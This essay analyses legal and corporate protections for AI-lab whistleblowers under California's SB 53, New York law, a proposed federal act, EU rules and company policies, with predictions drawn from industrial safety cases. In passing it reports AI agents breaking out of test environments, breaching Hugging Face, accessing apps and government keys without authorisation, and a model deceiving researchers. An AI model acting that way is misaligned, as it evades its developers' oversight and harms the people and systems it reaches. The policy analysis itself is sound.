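Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. Much of what AI safety staff worry about, such as a rushed test before a launch, is legal. As far as anyone has reported, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about loose monitoring before the Hugging Face breach did not accuse the company of breaking a law.

### Why a lawful danger is hard to report

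For decades, the Whistleblower Protection Act has covered federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that private-sector laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, they write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk of the Hugging Face breach beforehand and told a government body.

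Aviation engineers have less trouble with this, because the FAA has detailed rules for designing and building aircraft. An engineer who reports a dangerous part can usually point to a rule it violates. AI has few such rules. Legislators can protect reports of danger directly. They can also make companies' safety promises legally binding, so that staff can report a broken promise as a violation. California has done some of both.

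### What staff can report under SB 53

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

It isn't always clear which companies qualify, because they seldom publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published the same month, also named Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU rules govern.

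The law mainly protects a "covered employee," which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft causes injury or damage, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

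LawAI thinks this definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer whose coverage is unclear has to report without knowing whether the law applies.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

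- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

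Under these thresholds, an employee who is certain that a model will kill 40 people can't use this part of the law, but one who sees a 1 percent chance that it will kill 5,000 might be able to, if a court considers 1 percent "material." The definition doesn't quantify that word. LawAI points out that the risk of a cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the damage.

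The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. Each of the 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people. Heart attacks among Vioxx patients and overdoses on OxyContin happened one at a time, so a law with the same rule would not have covered a scientist or sales representative who warned about them.

The Hugging Face breach was the kind of event SB 53 addresses, since AI agents carried it out on their own. But the law would have protected an employee who foresaw it only if they also had reasonable cause to believe that the damage could exceed $1 billion or that more than 50 people could be killed or badly hurt.

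The other way to qualify is to report a violation of SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. If a company's framework promised close monitoring during tests, an employee could report loose monitoring as a violation without having to estimate deaths or damage. This also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

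### Where the report can go and what the worker can win

The statute, which FindLaw publishes in full, protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It therefore covers a warning to one's own manager. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, with which two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked.

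A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must send anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. At Boeing, Ed Pierson had to write to the directors himself, and none replied. A rule like this would have required Boeing to show them a report made through its anonymous channel, but would not have required them to act on it.

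An employee who acts in good faith may use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. According to LawAI, someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if their name leaks and the company retaliates.

An employee who sues must show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, as under AIR21. Before the case is decided, a judge can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. If California's courts are willing to use this power, an AI employee could get some relief within weeks, whereas John Barnett waited seven years for a hearing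 against Boeing.

California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in that much in about 11 minutes. A lawsuit could cost it more, but commentators disagree about how much. LawAI says a worker could win damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that because the law doesn't provide compensatory and punitive damages, there will be more litigation over what workers can get.

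Even if the law fully protects an employee who reports a risk, there may be no official with the power to act on the report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed the contractors, board members and officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Companies use contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so the amendments left out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

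### California's general law and New York's

Employees who don't qualify as covered can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It applies in every industry and protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. Karen White lost to Purdue under a stricter Florida law that required her to prove an actual violation. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent reports under section 1102.5.

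Section 1102.5 has become more useful to AI staff because SB 53 created new violations to report. It now covers any employee, including one in sales or hardware, who tells the Attorney General that a company has lied about its safety work or hidden a critical safety incident. But it doesn't cover contractors, or employees who report a danger that breaks no rule.

New York's general whistleblower law covers both, according to LawAI. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to a single person. It is therefore much better than California's law for an AI employee worried about a lawful product, but most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California.

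New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also requires more detailed safety frameworks than California does, which should give staff more violations to report.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican who had challenged OpenAI over its exit agreements, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The House has a companion bill, H.R.3460.

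That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In early December 2026 Congress was still working on the bill, so AI staff could not yet rely on any of these protections.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compared the bill of that name with good practice elsewhere. They support it but want Congress to strengthen it. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

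A worker who won could get the job back, double back pay and compensation. Companies could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a worker for a protected report, and could not force the dispute into private arbitration. The worker would have at least six years after the retaliation to bring a claim, compared with 90 days under AIR21.

The bill requires that the danger involve a "failure to appropriately respond" by the company, a phrase that could badly weaken it. Gitau and colleagues found no other federal whistleblower law with such wording, and they argue that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Under this wording, Boeing could have presented Scott Campbell's polite replies to Ed Pierson as an appropriate response, and a court might have taken years to decide whether they were.

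The phrase makes a worker's protection depend on information that the company holds, because a worker who reports in good faith can't always know what managers are doing about a danger. The bill's supporters could reply that the phrase gives companies a reason to deal with warnings, and protects a company that has already fixed the problem.

The bill also leaves out employees of independent evaluators, who don't work for the laboratory whose model they test. It doesn't cover violations of state law either, so a worker who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections unless the same conduct also broke a federal law or created a specific danger. The bill does not clearly cover equity that an employee has yet to earn, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay.

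### European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe and trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the timetable Kodama and Chen set out in January 2026, employees with contracts under EU law gained enforceable protection from retaliation in August 2026. This protection comes from Article 87 of the Act, which extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also covers self-employed contractors and people who help a whistleblower.

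Like section 1102.5, the directive mainly covers breaches of law, but it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act's rules are also broader than California's. They require the developers of the most powerful models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. A European employee who thinks a company barely tested its model may therefore be able to report that as a breach, which an American colleague could not do.

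The EU also has a Code of Practice that describes how companies can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not signed the Code. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they learned while working for the company, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Systemic risks include dangerous weapons capabilities, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

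That promise covers contractors and dangers that break no law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. As written, it is the broadest of the protections described here. But the company's commitment does not by itself give a dismissed contractor in California a claim in court. The worker would have to hope that European regulators took up the matter.

The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, compared with the week or so that OpenAI reportedly spent evaluating GPT-4o. This is only a recommendation, so a shorter period isn't automatically a breach, but a tester who asks for more time can cite the Code.

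### What the companies promise

In January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. When OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version that month, it said the policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules. The policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies and names several, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's Attorney General. Employees can also report anonymously through an "Integrity Line," which OpenAI has run since April 2024.

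OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The company may share "certain issues" with its board's audit committee, but it didn't specify which ones in its announcement. OpenAI also forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Most of the evidence an employee would need to show an outsider why a model is dangerous may count as a trade secret.

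AIWI criticised the policy because its ban on retaliation may not be legally binding and because it is unclear how separate the investigators are from OpenAI's executives. The company might also claim attorney-client privilege over an investigation, as Purdue did over documents in its bankruptcy, which would make the investigation harder for the employee to use in court.

Outsiders can read OpenAI's policy but can't check whether the company follows it. The announcement doesn't include the number of reports employees made, the number that led to changes, or what happened to the people who made them. OpenAI could publish this information without identifying anyone, as BP's ombudsman did when he counted workers' concerns by type.

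The other companies had published less.

| Company | What was public in January 2026 | Score for protecting safety whistleblowing from secrecy agreements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | 7 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | Some details, with a promise to publish the policy | 10 out of 10 |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | No full policy | 7 out of 10 |
| Meta | No full policy | 0 |
| xAI | No full policy | 0 |

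The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as reported by AIWI. Anthropic got full marks for stating that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. It had removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024. A zero means that a company had disclosed no such protection, though it may have one. The scores don't measure how companies treat people who report safety concerns.

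### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Laws and company policies help only if an employee decides to speak up. Since October 2026 two laboratories have also let outsiders look for problems themselves. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work full-time inside large banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

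OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI systems behave or work internally. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's unit members because the company they examine doesn't employ them. A laboratory can't fire METR's staff for reporting bad news about it, but it could end METR's access by refusing to renew the arrangement. METR also can't stop a release, whereas Boeing's unit members could refuse to approve an aircraft.

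Delaying publication can also keep the public from learning of a fault until after launch. If an evaluator finds a serious fault 10 days before a launch and agrees to wait 30 days before publishing, the public learns of it 20 days after the product goes on sale. The laboratory knows about the fault earlier, but it decides whether to fix it.

The evaluators also still depend partly on employees to tell them where to look, because six people can't read everything in a company with thousands of staff. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to, and it doesn't protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation. An employee who tips off METR is taking a risk unless company policy expressly allows such conversations.

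The US government is moving towards requiring outside checks on AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It also describes a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could then block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

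### A contractor and an under-tested release

A hypothetical case shows how these protections differ. A self-employed contractor in San Francisco tests models for a large AI laboratory that has signed the EU's Code. The laboratory gives her three days to find out whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. She thinks the work needs four weeks. No American law sets a minimum testing time, and the laboratory's published framework doesn't promise one. She warns the head of safety, then writes to California's Attorney General, and the laboratory ends her contract.

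Because she is a contractor, her claim fails under California law unless she can persuade a court that she was really an employee. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might be able to do that.

Another problem, which an employee would share, is that several of these laws protect warnings about a specific danger. She knows only that nobody has tested the model enough to find out whether it is dangerous, so the laboratory could argue that her complaint is about its procedures and identifies no danger. She would have a stronger case if her three days had produced something concrete, such as the model breaking into a practice network without help. She is less likely to have such evidence if the laboratory allows little testing.

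| Protection | Does it cover a contractor? | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Does it protect her report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only a catastrophic risk | No |
| California's section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not in San Francisco. In New York, perhaps |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if it becomes law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not now, and only perhaps if Congress passes it |
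| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for work under EU law | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Not in San Francisco. In the EU, perhaps, if such thin testing breaches the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, for systemic risks | Doubtful, because she wrote to California's Attorney General and not to a European authority |
| OpenAI's policy, if she worked there | The announcement mentions only employees | Yes, it covers concerns about AI safety | Unclear |

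If the laboratory's framework had promised four weeks of testing, the release would have broken SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then have protected an employee who reported it, but still not the contractor. She could pass her concern to an employee willing to report it. She could also tell an evaluator inside the laboratory, who could check the test records and publish a finding without naming her. None of the American laws in the table would clearly protect her for talking to the evaluator, and the laboratory might guess that she had done so.

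## What the record predicts for objections to AI releases

Whether an objection changes a release depends mostly on the company, while the law affects what the objector can win afterwards. The history of Boeing, BP, Merck and Purdue gives some basis for predicting how AI companies will behave. The predictions below cover the leading AI companies up to the end of 2028, and the percentages are rough judgements.

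| Prediction | It would be wrong if | Chance it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Objections in the last month before a launch change less than earlier ones | Companies alter or delay releases at least as often after late objections | 50% |
| Companies that punish objectors will say it was for conduct, performance or breaching confidentiality | Companies often admit that the objection was the reason | 95% |
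| Objectors who talk to outsiders fare worse than those who complain only internally | Both groups keep their jobs and duties about equally often | 60% |
| After a publicised dismissal, colleagues report fewer concerns internally | Reports per employee hold steady or rise, without a rise in hazards | 70% |
| Independent evaluators with access get more dangers fixed than hotlines do | Hotline reports lead to more fixes | 70% |
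| The public learns of overruled objections mainly from the press, legislators or courts | Companies disclose most of them first | 90% |

### Objections close to a launch

The older cases give only weak support to the idea that companies are more likely to reject a late objection because customers and investors by then expect the product on a certain date. Boeing's managers rejected synthetic airspeed while the company was still designing the 737 MAX, so objecting early didn't help. The cost of fixing a problem may predict a company's response better than the timing of the objection. One worker in Alaska wrote that BP dealt promptly with most concerns unless the repair was very expensive or meant shutting the plant down.

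The evidence from AI companies is also mixed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the *New York Times* article about the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives. They told the newspaper that OpenAI had added no security protocols after their warning. They sent the warning months before the breach, which left time to prevent it. But the warning may have come too late to change the release, because executives wanted to finish the tests then under way in time for a launch.

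The best evidence against the prediction is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because its researchers had voiced security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. It had also tried to deceive researchers in tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

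OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. Three days earlier, it had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Its president was due at the White House the next day. It also already had a new product to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. A late objection might be less likely to succeed at a company with no recent scandal and no other new product.

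### The reasons companies give

Boeing's lawyers brought up John Barnett's interpersonal skills, GE cited Richard Kucera's performance, and Acuren dismissed Stuart Sneed for a safety violation. Purdue's lawyer came closest to citing an objection as a reason when he told a jury that Karen White had lost her job partly over a disagreement about how to promote OxyContin, but he also argued that the promotion was legal and that her sales were poor.

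Confidentiality seems to be a more common reason for dismissal at AI companies. OpenAI attributed five of the six dismissals described earlier to leaks or the handling of sensitive information, and the sixth to discrimination against a colleague. All six cases come from one company, so other AI companies may rely more on complaints about performance, as Boeing and GE did.

The prediction is very likely to hold, but we would learn little from that about whether companies retaliate. An employer that dismisses someone for real misconduct will say so, and one that is retaliating has good reason to give the same explanation. Suppose retaliation and misconduct are equally likely before the company explains the dismissal. If 98 percent of retaliating companies cite misconduct, and so do all companies responding to real misconduct, hearing that explanation lowers the chance of retaliation only from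 50 to 49.5 percent.

### Talking to outsiders

The older cases don't show that talking to outsiders is more dangerous than objecting inside the company. Marc Kovac telephoned the Environmental Protection Agency and still worked for BP six years later. Martin Bickeboeller complained to the FAA and was still a senior engineer at Boeing seven years later. Stuart Sneed reported a corroded gas line to an investigator who worked with BP, and lost his job at a contractor. But Boeing required the engineers who acted for the FAA to get permission before contacting the agency, which suggests it wanted to control such conversations.

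Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 say the company objected to their outside contacts. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations," according to Koch. OpenAI denies dismissing them for speaking out. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring have not reported any punishment, but because they remain anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they were punished.

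Kovac and Bickeboeller went to government agencies, whereas METR is a private organisation. An employer that punishes someone for talking to a regulator risks breaking the law, but the law seldom gives the same protection to someone who talks to a private evaluator. Employees of AI laboratories may therefore risk retaliation mainly when they talk to evaluators, outside researchers and journalists.

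Many people take their objections outside the company only after managers have ignored them, and they might have been at greater risk of dismissal even if they had then stayed silent. A fair test would also have to account for this. With so few cases, the evidence supports a probability of about 60 percent at most.

### After a visible dismissal

At Boeing and in Alaska, some workers said they or their colleagues were afraid to speak, but nobody counted internal reports before and after a particular dismissal. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a counterexample: after the death of Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower, ten more employees disclosed their concerns publicly.

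A death is different from a dismissal, and the publicity may have persuaded people that somebody would finally listen. Public disclosures can also rise while internal reports fall, if employees stop trusting their managers. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for urgent concerns. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Wilson and colleagues don't say how many employees shared these views.

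After OpenAI dismissed her, Jasmine Wang wrote that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next," Forlini reported. Her warning is not a measurement, but companies will have some of the figures because California's SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous internal reports with their directors every quarter. Unless companies publish those figures, outsiders will not know whether the prediction is right.

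### Evaluators and hotlines

Unlike a hotline, an outside evaluator can look for a danger that no employee has reported, and can embarrass the company by publishing its findings. But independence is not enough. The FAA was independent of Boeing and had legal authority over it, yet it left most of the detailed work to Boeing's staff. BP's ombudsman had access and got a dangerous gas line repaired, but BP could end his contract.

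Some evidence also suggests that hotlines help. Stubben and Welch found fewer lawsuits at companies that used their hotlines more, though the hotlines may not have been the cause.

OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach and linked to METR's report when it published its own account on 26 August 2026. But METR came in only after the breach, so its work doesn't show that evaluators can prevent one. In late September, OpenAI signed a White House accord whose four commitments, according to Koch, included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which is weaker than legally binding. The first evaluators with access like an employee's started only that autumn, so it will take a year or two to see whether companies fix the problems these evaluators find.

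### How the public finds out

Purdue's sales notes about abuse took about two decades to become public. The emails warning OpenAI about monitoring became public within months, about ten weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the press revealed the emails, as it did many of the Purdue documents.

AI companies do publish information about their own failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the agents' misbehaviour and the gaps in the company's safeguards, which is much more than Purdue disclosed voluntarily. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

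The disclosure also came late. Koch argues that OpenAI reported the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman replied, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." A company may also find it easier to admit that it missed a technical sign than that its executives overruled an employee, because the second admission invites lawsuits and identifies someone to blame. This prediction is therefore one of the safest.

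### What is different at an AI laboratory

Some AI researchers can find another job quickly, which makes it easier for them to object to a release. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, both moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Ilya Sutskever founded his own company, Fortune reported. But many researchers also hold equity that they could lose, which makes objecting harder.

In the invented example of the 100 engineers, retaliation cost 24 months' pay, and only 10 people still spoke after a colleague's dismissal. Suppose they could all find equally good jobs within two months. An engineer would then speak if the repair was worth more than

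0.15 × 2 / 0.10 = 3 months' pay

and about 92 of the 100 would do so. If dismissal also cost each of them equity worth five years' pay, the total loss would be 62 months' pay. The repair would have to be worth 93 months' pay, and nobody would speak. Ready jobs therefore weaken the prediction that a dismissal silences colleagues, and equity at risk strengthens it. Ready jobs also make it easier to resign than to keep objecting.

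AI dissenters can reach an enormous audience. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The letter united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). A senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon's warning that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). One House Democrat said Congress should act "with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

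An audience of 100 million readers makes objections more likely to come out through the press and Congress, and it may make companies more careful about punishing a well-known critic. It helps most with general warnings, which reveal no secrets. It helps less when an engineer wants two more weeks of tests on a particular model, because the engineer has to convince a manager and readers can't judge the request.

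Executives at AI companies also share some of their critics' fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Altman has called for a slowdown too. It is hard to accuse an employee of disloyalty for raising a fear that executives share, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that executives sometimes act on it. This is a reason to doubt the prediction about late objections. But at Boeing, Scott Campbell agreed with Ed Pierson that tired people should not build aircraft, and the production line still kept running. An executive who believes that AI is dangerous can also believe that a competitor's model would be worse, and so favor release.

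AI staff have fewer agreed rules to cite than Boeing engineers, who can point to FAA regulations. When Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed the bar, she meant one that OpenAI had set. Without an outside standard, a company can reject an objection more easily, and investigators will struggle to judge later whether the company was wrong. Independent evaluators are therefore more useful than a hotline, because they can at least apply the same tests to several companies.

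Some of the harms feared from AI have no precedent. At Texas City, 23 deaths in 30 years supported the forecast that someone would soon be killed. Nobody has a similar count for AI catastrophes, so a manager can more easily call a warning speculative, especially an early one. Near misses are starting to provide some evidence. According to Condon, OpenAI's agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, and posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. A company could track these incidents, the way BP could have tracked leaks.

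Release cycles are also much shorter than in aviation. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month, and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a company releases a model every month and a proper check takes four weeks, almost every objection will come late. But a company loses less by skipping one version when another will soon be ready. Timing may therefore matter less than it did at Boeing, which is another reason to give that prediction only an even chance.

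### Exxon's Blackbeard well and the companies that listened

Investigators searched the files of Boeing, BP, Merck and Purdue because those companies had done harm, so the files may not be representative of other companies. Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, raised a similar objection in 2011, when a White House commission blamed the Deepwater Horizon disaster partly on lax practices in the oil industry. "The commission did not investigate the entire industry," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Exxon CEO Disputes Finding on BP that Industry Is Lax on Safety* (2011).

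Companies in the same industry can differ greatly, although Exxon had an interest in saying so. An analyst told Michigan Public's *Exxon After Valdez* (2010) that regulators had attributed 760 egregious and wilful refinery violations to BP over three years and one to Exxon.

Exxon is also an example of a company that listened. In 2006 it had spent more than a year and a half and nearly $200 million drilling a well called Blackbeard in the Gulf of Mexico. The drillers told management that they didn't think they could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Exxon abandoned the well. Exxon's spokesman gave this account three months after BP's explosion, when Exxon was keen to look careful. But Hart Energy reported at the time that drilling stopped at 30,067 feet, short of a target of about 32,000, because of excessive pressure. Shares in Newfield, one of Exxon's partners, fell by about 4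 percent the next day.

An oil analyst said that Exxon "didn't have the guts" to finish the well, according to Resilience's *Blackbeard’s return* (2010). About a year and a half later, a smaller company, McMoRan, drilled to the target depth. Its co-chairman claimed to have found at least half a billion barrels of oil and said Exxon had misread the situation.

McMoRan's success does not prove the drillers wrong. If finishing the well carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine crews in ten would have finished it safely. But the case shows why managers find it hard to heed a warning. Stopping was certain to cost Exxon money, and nobody could ever show what the company had gained by it. Thomas Hamilton, a former executive of both Exxon and BP, thought Exxon could afford to stop because of its "huge balance sheet." An AI company that depends on its next round of investment can less easily afford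 to do so.

A disaster may make a company listen to safety objections, but it isn't enough on its own. Exxon's spokesman traced the company's caution to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which a group of senior managers spent several months looking for weaknesses in the business. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach. But BP had the Deepwater Horizon disaster five years after the Texas City explosion.

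The missing cases matter most for the prediction about timing. When a manager agrees to another week of tests, no scandal or investigation follows, so late objections may succeed far more often than anyone knows. The same bias affects news about AI companies, because reporters hear about dismissals much more often than about such agreements. The prediction about companies' stated reasons is less affected, because it concerns only people the company punished.

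### Mistaken warnings and real secrets

Objectors can be wrong, as Kenneth Abbott apparently was about BP's Atlantis platform, or too vague to help. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the employees behind the 2024 open letter had accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The employees blamed their confidentiality agreements, which is a fair answer, but a company still needs details to investigate a danger.

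None of the predictions assumes that the objector is right, and even a doubtful warning will often justify a check. Companies could reasonably object to checks so long that they amounted to stopping the project. That could easily happen with monthly releases, so a company needs to decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to delay a launch.

OpenAI also has real security problems. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom the authorities accused of bugging a room where executives met. The accusation has nothing to do with the three researchers, but a company in that position will be stricter about private messages and outside contacts. AI companies are therefore more likely to punish such contacts and cite confidentiality, and it is harder to tell when they are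 doing so in bad faith.

Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, think whistleblowing conflicts with trade secrets less than companies fear. They point out that a test result showing a serious risk may not be a trade secret, even if the training method is. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets an employee disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official without liability. Wilson and colleagues found few whistleblowers who had revealed trade secrets.

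This argument works well for an employee who reports a failed test to an agency, but less well when the secret itself is the danger. The concerns about GPT-6 Astra involved an unpublished technique that could make the model harder to monitor, and an employee could hardly explain the problem without describing it. The exception for officials also leaves out private evaluators such as METR, who may understand the technique better than most officials.

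### What companies, legislators and employees could do

An AI company could set its launch date a fixed time after training ends, so that a delay in training doesn't shorten testing. It could require someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch to answer every serious objection in writing. It could write down, before any investigation starts, what staff may tell evaluators. Before dismissing someone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could show an outside reviewer the evidence, including how it treated others who broke the same rule. None of these measures would require the company to reveal secrets or accept every objection.

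Outsiders could test several of the predictions if companies published, each year, the number of safety concerns raised, the changes that followed, and how many of the people who raised them later left. If companies won't do this voluntarily, legislators could require it. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the people staff can safely tell about concerns, provided the evaluators protect trade secrets. Contractors could be protected too. Wilson and colleagues also want workers to be able to go to federal court if the Department of Labor hasn't decided their claim within 180 days. A minimum testing period, or an agreed set of tests, would give staff a rule to cite when they object to a release.

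An employee has the best chance of changing a release by objecting in writing before the date is fixed and asking for something specific, such as two weeks of tests for a particular ability. Saying what result would settle the matter also helps, because a manager can then agree to the tests without accepting that the model is dangerous. Colleagues who share the concern could sign the same message. Wilson and colleagues argue that if Boeing's whistleblowers had known of each other and come forward together, the company would have found it harder to dismiss their complaints one by one.

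Before talking to anyone outside the company, an employee should find out which conversations the law protects and get written permission for any others. Ordinary messages are safer than disappearing ones because they might later prove that the employee disclosed nothing confidential. Anyone offered money or equity for signing an agreement should see a lawyer first. Mark Radcliffe lost his claim against Purdue because he signed a release the day before his subpoena arrived.
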